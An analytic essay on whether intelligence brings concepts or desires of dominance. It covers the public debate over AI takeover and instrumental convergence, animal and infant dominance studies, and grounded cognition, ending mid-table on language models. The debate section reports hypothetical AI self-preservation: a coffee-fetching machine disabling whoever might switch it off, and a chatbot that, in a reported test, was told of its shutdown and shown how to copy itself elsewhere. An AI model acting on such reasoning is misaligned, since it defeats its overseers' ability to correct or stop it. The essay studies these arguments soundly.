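# Whether intelligence implies concepts of dominance and strategic ambition

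## The dispute, and the separate questions inside it

Some people warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day become capable enough to take control of the future away from humanity. Critics often object, on psychological grounds, that humans owe their taste for dominance to their descent from primates that competed for rank. Machines have no such ancestry, so in the critics' view anyone who expects them to seize power is reading a primate's motives into them. Those who worry usually accept the point about ancestry but deny that it settles the matter. They argue that a machine might seek control over events without any taste for it, because control is useful for almost any purpose. The dispute raises the more general question of how far intelligence by itself brings with it ideas about dominance or large ambitions.

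### The public exchange

One round of the argument began in November 2014 on Edge.org, a website where scientists comment on one another's essays. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had argued in Edge's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) that the danger of a cheap assassination drone, for example, comes from the drone and hardly at all from the software that steers it. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, commented with a different complaint, that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He asked why superhumanly intelligent robots, even if they existed, would want to depose their masters.

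The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, answered on 18 November in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). MIRI welcomed Pinker's agreement that intelligence and goals are independent, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the orthogonality thesis. It also agreed that picturing AIs as megalomaniac despots would be anthropomorphism. But it was concerned that taking over the world is "a really good idea for almost any goal function", even calculating digits of pi. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, then added a comment to the Edge conversation. In the passage reproduced by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, he was concerned about a machine that makes very good decisions according to a utility function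 (a score for ranking outcomes) that does not quite match human values, rather than about "spooky emergent consciousness".

Pinker repeated the charge almost word for word the next year in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He also considered a machine that pursues one goal and disregards human safety, but argued that progress is slow and people will have plenty of time to build in safeguards, as they did with table saws. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science adaptation of his book *Enlightenment Now*, he called the underlying mistake "a confusion of intelligence with motivation". He said a designed intelligence could as easily resemble the shmoos, cartoon creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners. He also quoted Russell as an ally, for the remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall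 down, they just call it building bridges. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker separated the fear of a machine that seeks domination from the fear of one that subjugates people by accident while pursuing a goal they gave it, and rejected both.

On 26 September 2019 Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. Zador and LeCun argued that people overestimate the threat of accidental AI takeover because they "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance". In their view, intelligence does not generate that drive any more than horns do, and AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct.

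LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and Ben Pace later reproduced the argument that followed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). A commenter, Elliot Olds, told LeCun that he had never addressed the concern of the people he was criticising, which was that machines would seek power and survival as means to other goals. Russell added that a machine whose only reward comes from fetching coffee would, in a suitably simple model, disable a human who might switch it off. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun what he thought of that.

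LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only to a fantasy world where people are clever enough to design superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared such machines to cars without brakes, which would kill people but which nobody builds. Zador doubted the model behind the argument, because a robot that was not omnipotent would invite retaliation by attacking humans, while an omnipotent one would have endless gentler ways to protect its off switch. Russell answered that companies give powerful systems the wrong objective all the time, and gave the example of LeCun's employer, Facebook, which had maximised clicks and later stopped. LeCun found that example reassuring because Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective.

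Towards the end, LeCun suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of inadvertently building a system that has a bad objective nobody can modify and enough power to threaten humanity's existence. Bengio similarly thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle the mismatch between a machine's goals and their own. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not.

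Russell replied that October in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He quoted Pinker and LeCun and argued that a machine will seek survival and resources whether or not engineers build in those desires, because they will arise "as subgoals of any objective we do build in". In June 2020, he and Pinker appeared together on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Pinker again distinguished a "will to power" from "collateral damage". Russell said he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who took a will to dominance to be the problem, and called that view a straw man.

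LeCun took up the subject again on Twitter in 2023. He wrote that humans would remain the "apex species" even after AI systems became more intelligent than they are, and that equating intelligence with dominance was the main fallacy in the debate. He argued that brilliant staff members often work for less brilliant politicians without wanting to replace them, and that people would design AI to be like such staff. Critics answered that nobody yet knows how to design such an AI, and that dictators have often started out as trusted subordinates. Bengio, who had mostly moderated in 2019, was by then publicly arguing the worried side. He and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, and people disputed the outcome in the forum thread *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

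### Answers to different questions

Pinker keeps asking why a machine would want to rule, and MIRI and Russell reply that ruling would be useful to it. Both could be right, since something can be useful to a machine that doesn't want it for its own sake. The two sides barely differ on the narrower point that intelligence does not determine goals, which is known as the orthogonality thesis. Russell illustrates it with a self-driving car, which does not start refusing certain addresses when it becomes a better driver. Pinker told him on the podcast that the thesis was a fancy name for a distinction of David Hume's.

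The worried side has contributed to the confusion. Russell insisted on Facebook that his coffee machine had "no desire for power", then wrote in his article that machines would have "those emotions anyway". He meant subgoals both times, but someone who had read only the article could reasonably think he was making a claim about desire. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, described a test in which researchers told a chatbot that it would be shut down and explained how it might copy itself to another server. He concluded, "They want to survive like we do." When the magazine's reporter asked whether the chatbot really had a survival instinct, Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. An agent could reason this way without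 the humanlike wish to survive that Hinton had first attributed to the chatbot.

Some sceptics do address the argument that survival and power are useful for most goals. Pinker told Russell that an iPhone takes no steps to avoid running out of power, and that a bee dies stinging in defence of its colony, so a system with goals need not put its own survival first. LeCun argued in the Facebook thread that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, on the website Human Progress, argues against the reasoning on the ground that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control. The AI researcher Alex Turner, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, thought that everyone in the 2019 thread should instead have been debating how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best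 course for an agent, given its surroundings and what people believe about its objective.

Much of LeCun's case, and a good deal of Pinker's, is a forecast that engineers will test their machines, install safeguards and correct mistakes in time. That forecast matters a great deal for how dangerous AI is, but it is little evidence about the nature of intelligence. Setting it aside leaves four questions.

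- Does intelligence bring the concept of dominance, that is, of a relation in which one individual regularly prevails when its goals conflict with another's?
- Can a mind whose needs are unlike human needs understand planetary control as a goal? Planetary control means being able to settle what happens on Earth in the respects one cares about, with nobody able to prevent it.
- Does intelligence bring a desire for such control?
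- Does intelligence lead an agent to pursue such control as a means to something else?

The participants in the public exchange argue almost entirely about desire and means, and take the concept and the understanding for granted. MIRI's pi-calculating machine gets rid of humans because they might build nuclear bombs or rival AIs, so it must already be able to think of humans as agents who could interfere with it. Pinker's shmoos have plenty of ingenuity and no ambition, but he does not say whether a shmoo could understand what a conquistador wants.

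### Terms

The disputants use several ordinary words in more than one sense, and some of the disagreement comes from that.

- Intelligence is the ability to find effective means to goals across many kinds of situation. A crow that bends a wire to hook food out of a tube, and on another day drops stones into a jar to raise the water, shows some of it.
- An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A taxi driver who watches the traffic and picks a route is an agent, and so is a program that does the same job.
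- A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. For a child on a beach, the sandcastle is usually the whole point.
- An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. The same child wants a bucket because the castle needs one.
- A drive is a standing push towards some kind of behaviour, which operates whether or not the agent has worked out what the behaviour is good for. A newborn roots for the breast without any view on nutrition.
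- An agent has a concept when it can recognise instances of a notion, draw inferences with it and use it in plans. A motorist who sees a row of brake lights, expects a long wait and takes the next exit has the concept of a traffic jam.

The definition of intelligence is close to the sceptics' own. Pinker defines it as the ability "to deploy novel means to attain a goal", and Zador and LeCun define it as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. All of these definitions leave open which goals an intelligent agent has. But Pinker also uses the word more broadly. He wrote in 2018 that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", and that the ability to work out what a speaker means by a request is too. He told Russell in 2020 that a machine pursuing one goal regardless of everything else would be "self-evidently unintelligent".

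Russell objected that Pinker's broader sense of "intelligent" makes the word mean behaving as people would wish. He said that several goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures, and that the ranking will leave out things nobody thought to list, such as the colour of the sky. Pinker could fairly answer that people do expect competent engineers and assistants to balance one aim against another. The two men partly disagree about what the word means. In the narrow sense, an intelligent machine could be superb at finding ways to achieve its goals and indifferent to everything people care about. Some such machines do not count as intelligent in Pinker's sense, but that leaves open whether anyone could build one.

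The word "goal" is also ambiguous. In *What Does AI Want*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says it is perhaps an unfortunate accident that one word covers both the drives of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self and a deep impulse towards self-preservation, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of programmed systems. He denies that any AI system so far has goals of the evolved kind. The two kinds surely differ, but the reply from usefulness requires only that a system have a target and be able to plan towards it. Russell, who describes the agent as the central technical concept in AI, can say that a machine has a goal without implying that it has a self.

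### Cases that pull the questions apart

Consider a pacifist historian who has spent her career on the Mongol conquests. She can explain how a khan kept his commanders loyal and which vassals were likely to defect, and she could probably draft a workable campaign. She has no wish to rule over anyone. Her concept of dominance is richer than that of most people who hold power, and no desire has come along with it. (One person of this sort cannot tell us whether intelligence makes the desire more *likely*, which is a question about many minds.)

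A hen is nearly the reverse case. She pecks at the birds below her, gives way to those above and fights for a better place, so she has a drive for rank. But this behaviour doesn't require a theory of power, and it would be odd to say that she has ambitions beyond the flock. How much of the flock's order she represents is an empirical question.

A country doctor who hates committees might still campaign for a seat on the water board because the town pump is giving his patients cholera. He badly wants control of the board, but as an instrumental goal. Someone who looked for a desire for office in his character would find none and might wrongly predict that he won't run. Once the pump is clean, he may well resign. LeCun made a similar point about the coffee machine, which has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. It therefore matters a good deal whether an agent's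 final goal can ever be finished.

Understanding dominance is also different from understanding control of a planet. A six-year-old can know who bosses whom in the playground without knowing that there is a planet to control. She would need to learn about distance, governments and armies before the idea of controlling a planet meant anything to her, and more playground experience might not help.

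The answers to some of these questions constrain the answers to others. An agent that cannot represent planetary control in any form cannot plan for it as a means to its goals. It might still gain a great deal of control without having the idea, by taking one useful resource after another.

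## What dominance is, and which minds represent it

Zoologists have studied dominance since 1922, when the Norwegian Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe published his observations of domestic hens. At the age of ten, he had learned to tell the birds apart and begun recording which of them pecked which. He could arrange the flock in a rough "pecking order", from hens that could peck all the others to hens that all the others pecked. Biologists have since found broadly similar hierarchies in nearly all animal societies, including human ones (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022, *The centennial of the pecking order*).

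### A relation between two individuals

The idea became harder to apply in the middle of the century, when primatologists took it up. Many primates have no signal as clear as a peck, so researchers often judged dominance by who got the food or the matings. These measures agreed poorly with one another and with aggression. Researchers also disagreed about whether dominance belongs to an individual, as weight does, or to a relationship. A 1993 review by Carlos Drews did a lot to settle this. Drews defined dominance as a pattern in the repeated contests between two individuals, in which the same one keeps winning and the other normally yields instead of escalating.

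An animal is always dominant *over* some other animal. A hierarchy is the set of these pairwise relations, and a rank summarizes one animal's place in it. The top hen in a weak flock might rank last in a stronger flock without having changed at all. In spotted hyenas and many Old World monkeys, the young inherit their mothers' rank, so a hyena cub can outrank much stronger adults.

Psychologists tend to say that one individual dominates another if it regularly prevails when their goals conflict, with or without fighting. This looser definition is easier to apply to people and machines.

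Dominance is different from aggression. An animal that attacks everyone and loses is aggressive but subordinate, and an established dominant animal may rarely need to fight. Vulturine guineafowl, which have steep hierarchies, direct their more demanding attacks mainly at birds close to them in rank and use less demanding ones on birds further down.

Prestige also gives some individuals more influence than others. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished it from dominance in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001). In their account, people freely defer to someone with unusual skill or knowledge because deferring gives them the chance to stay close and learn, whereas they defer to a dominant individual because they would lose something by refusing. A master potter's apprentices, for example, may listen closely to everything she says, but they can leave whenever they like.

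Authority is a right to direct others that comes with a role and is limited to it. A junior customs officer can make a government minister open his suitcase, but she can't make him lend her his car. Control over things differs from both authority and dominance because things have no goals. A lock-keeper controls the water level, but water can't compete with her or submit to her. Power, in the sense of the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, includes control over things, so an agent alone on a planet could be very powerful without dominating anyone.

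### Four hard cases

Japanese knotweed can take over a riverbank and shade out nearly everything else that grows there. Ecologists call such a plant dominant, but it isn't dominant in the ethologists' sense, because the nettles beside it run out of light rather than learn to give way. The knotweed takes over without any dominance relation or any representation of one.

A chess engine that beats the same club player every evening is harder to classify. Their goals conflict and the engine always wins, so on the looser definition it dominates him at chess. On Drews's definition it probably doesn't, because the man plays every game out instead of yielding. If he began resigning on the first move, the case for calling it dominance would be stronger. Either way, an ordinary engine keeps no record of whom it has beaten. It calculates the replies an opponent might make without using the fact that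 this opponent usually loses.

A village elder whose advice everyone follows may have only prestige. The difference shows when somebody wants something he opposes. He dominates the villagers if they give up a field because he could have their families shut out of the well, even if they also admire him, but not if they hear him out and then do as they please. Real elders probably often have some of both, and the research that Strauss and colleagues summarise suggests that dominance and prestige coexist in human groups.

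Suppose a firm owns the only water supply in a town. Its customers complain, but they always pay its price. This fits the looser definition, though nobody fights. The primatologist Rebecca Lewis would class it as leverage, which comes from controlling a resource that others cannot take by force. She argues that biologists who look only at strength and fighting get an incomplete picture of power in animal groups.

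### Having a rank and knowing about ranks

An animal can have a rank without knowing anything about ranks. In many species, an animal that wins a contest becomes more likely to win the next one, and an animal that loses becomes more likely to lose again. A simple change in readiness to fight could explain this, and it pushes a group towards a hierarchy even if no member keeps track of any other. However, these effects alone may not produce hierarchies as linear as those found in many animals. Groups also form more linear hierarchies when their members can observe one another's contests, which suggests that at least some animals respond to more than their own wins and losses.

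To track her own rank, a hen has to recognise each flockmate and remember whether to peck her or give way. She could do this with one remembered response per bird, without knowing how the others rank relative to each other. Ravens must track their own ranks even when group membership keeps changing. Strauss and colleagues describe wild groups in which linear hierarchies emerged despite such changes.

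Some birds work out their own standing by watching others. In *Pinyon Jays Use Transitive Inference to Predict Social Dominance* (2004), Guillermo Paz-y-Miño and colleagues let pinyon jays, which live in large flocks, watch a stranger encounter birds they knew. Jays that had seen the stranger beat one of their superiors were quicker to submit when they met the stranger themselves. They seem to have combined what they saw with what they knew about their own rank.

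Logan Grosenick, Tricia Clement and Russell Fernald tested fish in a similar way in *Fish Can Infer Social Rank by Observation Alone* (2007). A male cichlid watched staged fights among five other males, in which A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E. The experimenters then gave him a choice of two of these males to approach. Bystanders spent more time near the weaker male, E rather than A and D rather than B. The choice between B and D is more informative, because each had won one fight and lost one, and they had never fought each other. A sceptic could still say that B seemed stronger to the bystander just from appearing next to the unbeaten A, in which case the fish needn't represent an order.

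The evidence for representing the ranks of others is stronger in baboons. Females inherit their rank, and whole families rank above other families. In *Hierarchical Classification by Rank and Kinship in Baboons* (2003), Thore Bergman and colleagues played wild females sequences of recorded calls that sounded like a lower-ranking female threatening a higher-ranking one, who screamed. Listeners responded more strongly to apparent rank reversals between families than to those within a family. A baboon who had learned only whom to threaten and whom to avoid would have no reason to treat these cases differently. The playbacks are good evidence that baboons recognise others' ranks and have expectations about them, which is most of what having a concept requires, but they are not evidence that baboons use this knowledge in plans.

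### Animals that live alone

If a grasp of rank comes from life in groups, solitary animals should have less of it. The evidence on this is thin. On Drews's definition, an animal that rarely meets the same rival twice can't have many dominance relations in the wild, but it may be able to form them. Golden hamsters live alone. In Wen-Sung Lai and Robert Johnston's *Individual Recognition After Fighting by Golden Hamsters* (2002), males fought in the laboratory, and losers later avoided the male who had beaten them more than they avoided an unfamiliar one.

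In *Social Complexity and Transitive Inference in Corvids* (2003), Alan Bond, Alan Kamil and Russell Balda trained pinyon jays and the less social western scrub-jays on pairs of colours that belonged to a hidden order. The pinyon jays learned faster and more accurately. That fits the idea that social life sharpens this kind of reasoning, though the study covered only two species and scrub-jays are not strictly solitary. The pinyon jays did well even though the colours had nothing to do with rivals. The researchers did not test whether a solitary animal can represent a relation between two other animals, which would bear more directly on the question.

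### What infants expect

Infants can't report their expectations, so psychologists measure how long they look. An infant watches short animations that introduce some characters, then sees two endings. If infants look longer on average at one ending, researchers usually infer that it surprised them because they had expected the other.

*Big and Mighty* (Thomsen et al., 2011) reports five studies of this kind with 144 infants. The characters were a big block and a small block, each with an eye and a mouth. Infants first saw each block cross a platform alone, in opposite directions. Then both blocks set out at once, met in the middle and bumped into each other repeatedly. In one ending, the small block bowed down and moved aside to let the big one pass. In the other, the big block gave way. Sixteen infants aged 11 to 16 months looked for an average of 20 seconds when the big block gave way and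 12 seconds when the small one did. A second study tested 16 infants in each of four age groups to find the age at which this difference appears.

| Age | Looking time when the big block yields | Looking time when the small block yields | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.0 s | 8.2 s | 0.13 |
| 9 months | 11.9 s | 6.7 s | 0.073 |
| 10 months | 21.7 s | 14.4 s | 0.048 |
| 12–13 months | 29.0 s | 18.0 s | 0.0015 |

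The result at 12 to 13 months is clear, but the one at 10 months only just reaches the usual significance threshold of 0.05. It would not reach it on a two-tailed test, which allows for differences in either direction.

The other three studies tested simpler explanations. When a block made the same bow alone on the stage, infants looked about equally long whichever block it was (6.9 and 6.3 seconds), which suggests that they didn't simply enjoy watching a large object fall over. Ten-month-olds also showed no reliable difference when one block bowed behind the other's back without any conflict between them. Infants also didn't distinguish the endings when the experimenters removed the faces and the conflict and kept only the way one block hid the other from view.

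Dominance is a pattern over many encounters. Mascaro and Csibra (2012), in *Representation of stable social dominance relations by human infants*, asked whether infants expect the same individual to keep winning. Bas and Sebastian-Galles (2021) describe the procedure in *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance*. One figure was collecting items when a second figure of the same size began to take each item first. Twelve-month-olds, but not nine-month-olds, then expected the second figure to win a contest over a new kind of item. In a harder version, one figure pushed another out of a walled area, and the two later competed for an object. Only 15-month-olds expected the figure that had done the pushing to win the object.

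Infants who saw A prevail over B and B over C formed no expectation about A and C. Mascaro and Csibra concluded that infants treat dominance as a relation between two agents, and not as a quality that each agent has in some amount. (Later experimenters, using puppets, did find signs of the missing inference.)

Mascaro and Csibra (2014), in *Human Infants' Learning of Social Structures*, moved from pairs to larger groups. They showed 15-month-olds films in which A pushed B away, B pushed C away and C pushed D away. When the order of the films made the chain easy to build up, 19 of 24 infants looked longer at a later contest in which B beat A. When the order left the chain in two pieces until the end, only 11 of 24 did. Infants seem to try to fit each new relation into a structure they are already building. They also seemed to have more trouble when the relations ran in a circle, with C dominating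 A, although that comparison was less clear-cut.

Infants also take into account whether a character's allies can see a conflict. In *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access*, Pun, Birch and Baron (2022) showed 48 infants, aged 9 to 12 months, two groups of three characters. Each group sent one member across a platform, and the two collided while a barrier blocked the view of one group's remaining members. The infants looked for 13.62 seconds when the winner's allies had been unable to see the conflict and 9.68 seconds when they had been able to. Thirty-six of the 48 looked longer when the winner's allies had been unable to see.

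In a second experiment, one group had three members and the other had two, but none of the allies could see the contest. Infants did not expect the member of the larger group to win. Pun and colleagues took this to mean that infants don't judge by group size alone. This result is weaker evidence than the first experiment's, because infants who hadn't followed the events would also have shown no difference.

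Infants appear to find rank harder to grasp without a show of force. Bas and Sebastian-Galles filmed two adults of similar build who reached for the same teddy bear and looked at each other, after which the same one always took it. Eighteen-month-olds expected that adult to get a contested armchair as well, but 15-month-olds did not. In *Infants’ representation of asymmetric social influence*, Bas, Sebastian-Galles and colleagues (2023) found that infants between 12 and 18 months also keep track of who imitates whom. Being imitated is a form of influence that involves no contest and is closer to prestige than to dominance.

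### How much weight looking times can bear

All of this depends on what a long look means. Mascaro and Csibra point out that the infants in their 2014 experiments may have looked away sooner from the expected winner because it was easier to take in, rather than looking longer at the unexpected winner because it surprised them. They would still have had to remember the relation.

The samples are also small, and researchers discard many infants who fuss or look away at the wrong moment. Bas and colleagues kept 48 infants and excluded 74, half of them for missing the crucial event. They calculated that a group of 16, the size Thomsen used for each age, is only large enough to reliably detect effects of at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. So a null result in a group that small, such as the eight-month-olds, is weak evidence that there is no effect.

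Failed replications of a related finding give more reason for caution. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who hindered it. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reported that a coordinated study of hundreds of infants across dozens of laboratories also failed to reproduce the preference.

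Whether infants prefer helpers is still an open question. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, found that infants looked more at consistent helpers, and they cite meta-analyses that favour the effect even when failed replications are included. The parallel with dominance research is also imperfect, because infants in Hamlin's earlier studies chose by reaching, while the dominance researchers measured how long infants looked at an outcome.

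The exact ages in the dominance studies are still uncertain. The broader claim, that infants around their first birthday expect some individuals to prevail over others, is better supported, because laboratories at Harvard and in Budapest, Vancouver and Barcelona reached it with quite different displays. There is also evidence from slightly older children that doesn't involve looking times. In *Children and Adults Use Physical Size and Numerical Alliances in Third-Party Judgments*, Lourenco, Bonny and Schwartz (2016) asked three-year-olds which of two groups would win a cake or a jar of cookies. The children went by the characters' size when the groups were small and by the number of characters when the groups were large, as adults did.

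### People who understand dominance and prevent it

Some human groups understand dominance well and work to keep it from taking hold. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm made this case in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) and *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). He surveyed reports on foragers and other small societies without strong leaders, and argued that their equality takes continual effort. Others criticize and ridicule a man who boasts or gives orders. If he persists, they may ignore him, move away or drive him out, and in extreme cases they kill him. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people belittle the meat that a successful hunter brings home so that he doesn't come to think of himself as a chief.

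Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the rank and file jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. To do this, people must recognise a bid for dominance early, foresee where it will lead and coordinate a response. They use the concept of dominance more fully than the infants in the studies did, and they use it to stop anyone from ruling.

This equality often holds mainly among adult men, and some foragers, such as those of the Pacific Northwest Coast, had nobles and slaves. Boehm thinks the wish to dominate is common enough among egalitarian foragers that they need defences against it. His cases therefore show that people can understand dominance without living under it, but they aren't examples of people who have the concept and no desire to dominate.

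### Where the concept comes from

Evolution has probably made dominance easier for humans and some other animals to learn. Larger animals tend to win contests across a very wide range of species, many languages describe the powerful as big or high, and infants use size to predict a winner before they can talk. Thomsen notes that infants of nine or ten months are too young to have taken part in dominance fights themselves, though they may have lost toys to older brothers and sisters. She argues that they could apply such experiences to a pair of bouncing blocks only if they already saw both situations as conflicts between goals. Her argument is plausible, but infants would still have much to learn. Mascaro and Csibra leave open whether infants rely on a mechanism specific to dominance or on a general one for handling order.

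A mind without this ancestry might still be able to form the concept. Ruling that out would require evidence that general learning cannot produce it, which the animal and infant experiments were not designed to provide. The definition of dominance suggests that an outsider could learn a good deal about it, because observers can record who gave way to whom. Biologists have gathered a century of these records in *DomArchive*, and they have several methods for calculating each animal's rank from them. A program that does the calculation recovers the rank order without having a rank of its own. It hardly has the concept of dominance, since it makes no plans and can't recognise a contest outside its table of results, but the records contain the order for any learner able to find it.

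Schjelderup-Ebbe worked out the hens' pecking order as an outside observer, by watching them and keeping notes. A critic could fairly reply that, as a primate, he already had the concept of dominance before he studied them.

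## Whether concepts depend on a body and an evolutionary past

People who study dominance have some experience of it themselves. As small children, they were probably pushed over, and they knew adults who could pick them up against their will. If the concept of dominance consists of experiences like these, a machine without them cannot have the concept, however fluently it writes about dominance. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much of a concept is experience, and power is one of the examples they have studied most.

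### Three views of what a concept is

Proponents of grounded cognition hold that people think with the same systems they use to perceive, act and feel. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1999 that thinking about a lemon means partly re-creating what it is like to see, hold and taste one. Researchers often call this embodied simulation. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* describes it as the activation of sensory, motor and emotional representations that reflect the experience.

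Abstract concepts such as authority are harder to account for, because nobody can see or taste them. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson proposed that people understand them through metaphors taken from bodily life. English speakers say an official has *high* status and a province is *under* an empire's control. Lakoff and Johnson thought these phrases show how people think about power as well as how they talk about it.

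In its strong form, grounded cognition is the view that a concept is made of sensory, motor and emotional experience, so a mind without that experience lacks the concept. The weak form is the view that experience shapes the concepts people have, but that a mind could get them in another way. Some positions, such as Guy Dove's, fall in between. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) describes Dove as holding that human knowledge of meanings rests only partly on the senses and partly on language itself, but that people can learn so much from language only because they have a bodily foundation to start from.

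On a rival view, a concept's role in reasoning determines which concept it is. Someone has the concept of dominance if she knows what follows from "Ann dominates Ben." She would know, for instance, that Ben will probably give up the better seat and that an outsider who beats Ann could probably beat Ben too. The philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom developed a demanding version, in which a thinker must also be able to give reasons for her claims and answer for them to others. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have defended a less demanding version for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting text. They argue that meaning comes from the relations among a system's internal states, and that a language model could have those relations without a body.

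I think the inferential view needs to add at least one requirement, which is a link between a mind's reasoning and events. Suppose a mind knows only that some relation runs one way between pairs of things and tends to form chains. That fits dominance, but it also fits "is upstream of" and "is older than". Further inferences would narrow it down, but the mind would still need the link to recognise a case of dominance. A program that reads the logs of delivery robots, and finds that one of them always backs away from a doorway when another arrives, has the right general kind of link, so the link doesn't have to be a human body.

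### Power and height

Thomas Schubert tested the link between power and height in the five studies of *Your Highness* (2005). People shared a picture of power as a vertical difference, and a group's position on the screen affected how powerful they judged it to be. They were slower and made more mistakes when the position didn't fit, for example when the powerful group appeared at the bottom. Since people also associate "up" with "good", Schubert ran the fifth study to rule out that they were responding to goodness. *Grounding of abstract concepts related to power* supports his finding with the pair dictatorship and democracy, in which the more powerful concept is less pleasant but still went with greater vertical extension.

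Later work has had mixed results. In 2007 Steffen Giessner and Schubert reported that people judged a manager more powerful when a longer line separated him from his subordinates in an organisation chart. The effect was 0.55 standard deviations. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published experiments, found almost no effect (0.03). In *Power and Vertical Positions in an Organization Chart* (2019), Giessner and Schubert accepted that their original result was a false positive and ran two new studies, registering the hypotheses and analyses in advance.

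In the first study, 126 students read about a manager with either a lot of power or very little, and then placed his box in a chart. Those who had read about the powerful manager put the box 1.21 standard deviations higher. In the second, 466 students saw charts with two leaders. They rated one leader's power at 5.09 out of 7 when he stood above the other and 4.81 when the two were level. How far above he stood made no difference. So only the order seems to matter, which fits dominance, since rank is also an order. Giessner and Schubert also warn that the published effects in this field are probably too large, because journals favour positive results.

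A related claim has less support. *Personality Dominance and Preferential Use of the Vertical Dimension of Space* reported, from two studies with a total of 96 people, that dominant individuals respond faster to signals above or below them. FORRT's replication record lists one attempt to repeat the finding, and it failed.

Even the results that hold up are weak evidence for the strong claim. A student who puts a powerful manager at the top of a chart may just know how people draw charts. The reaction times may reflect a general tendency to respond faster when the "plus" ends of two scales coincide, whatever the scales are. People also associate power with more than height. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *What Directions Do We Look at Power from?*, found that after reading words for older relatives, people identified letters faster at the top, on the right and in front. *Measurement of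 the Vertical Spatial Metaphor of Power Concepts* adds that in Chinese culture people often picture power as large and gold, and the lack of it as small and grey.

One recent experiment fits the weak claim better than the strong one. Xi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reshapes the Mental Representation of Social Hierarchy*, tracked the eyes of 65 students as they read words for people of high, middle and low social class. In the control group, the gaze drifted higher after words for higher classes. Students who had just written about a time when they held power over someone showed no such drift. Presumably they still knew which class was which, so the upward look can't be essential to the concept. (The groups were small, and in the control group the direct comparison between high-class and low-class words missed statistical significance after correction.)

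### People who have never seen colour

Testing the strong claim properly requires learners who lack the relevant experience. People blind from birth have never seen colour, yet they acquire much of the structure of colour concepts. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite several studies in which people born with little or no sight represented and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Brain imaging also suggests that blind and sighted people hold knowledge of object colours in a shared region of the temporal lobe, even though the blind participants' visual cortex showed no representation of colour.

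A woman born blind may know that orange is closer to red than to blue, and that a green banana isn't ripe. She can't see which banana is green, but she can find out with a phone that reads colours aloud. She lacks the visual experience, and perhaps some fine detail that nobody puts into words. For most purposes, she can still reason about colour and use it in her plans.

This is strong evidence that people can have a concept without the sense most closely tied to it. It is weaker evidence about minds with no body. Xu and colleagues point out that blind people can draw on touch and internal sensation, and that the studies often covered only a narrow range of words. Blindness also removes very little of the experience relevant to a concept like dominance, since a blind child still meets plenty of people bigger than she is.

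### Language models and human ratings

Language models lack far more. Xu and colleagues compared four of them with human raters on about 4,442 words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The models received the same instructions as the people and rated each word on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting or concrete a word is. Six covered the senses, and five covered actions with parts of the body.

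Agreement was best on the first seven scales. A 2023 version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gives the median correlations for the two OpenAI models. (A correlation of 1 would mean that a model put the words in exactly the same order as people did, and 0 that there was no relation.)

| Model | Scales outside the senses and movement | Sensory and motor scales |
|---|---|---|
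| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

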